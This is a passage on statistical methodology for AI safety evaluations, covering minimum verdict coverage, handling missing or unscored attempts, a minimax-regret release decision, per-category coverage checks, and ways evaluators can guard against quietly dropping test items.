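A separate minimum for the share of attempts with verdicts is useful when the limit is high. In a capability test with a limit of 50%, a run with no successes and 45% of its verdicts missing would satisfy the formula. But a fault that stopped nearly half the attempts may well have damaged some of the others. A minimum of 95% would require the evaluator to repair the setup first.

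When the limit is very low, the strict rule may be impossible to meet, especially in long agent tests where some crashes are almost inevitable. The evaluator could then assume that at most a share q of the missing attempts were harmful, and accept a missing share of up to (T − h/n)/q. With a limit of 10%, a known harmful share of 5% and a q of 50%, coverage could fall to 90%. The evaluator should justify q with evidence, such as a hand-graded random sample of the missing attempts, and should fix the rule before seeing the scores.

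When a decision can't wait for more verdicts, Manski recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a decision's result and the best result available in hindsight. Suppose the unsafe rate could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, the limit is 10%, and missing the limit by a percentage point is equally bad in either direction. Releasing the model could be wrong by up to 15 points and holding it back by up to 5, so the evaluator should hold it back. Someone who thinks needless delay is more than three times as bad per point would release it. Evaluators who use this method therefore have to state how they weigh the two errors.

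Inspect's error tolerance can serve as a rough minimum for coverage, but it counts only errors. A run with errors in 10% of its attempts and unreadable grades in another 15% can stay within a 10% tolerance even though its coverage is 75%. The evaluator has to add a check for unscored attempts.

The minimum coverage should also apply to each important category of prompt. If four attempts are missing from a set of 200, overall coverage is 98%, but all four could come from a group of ten prompts about nerve agents. Coverage of that group would be only 60%.

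A strict minimum gives evaluators a reason to retry items until they get a verdict, label errors as refusals, or remove troublesome items from the plan. They can guard against removals by publishing the planned list before the run begins, or a digital fingerprint of the list if the prompts are secret. Any item removed later then still counts as planned and missing.
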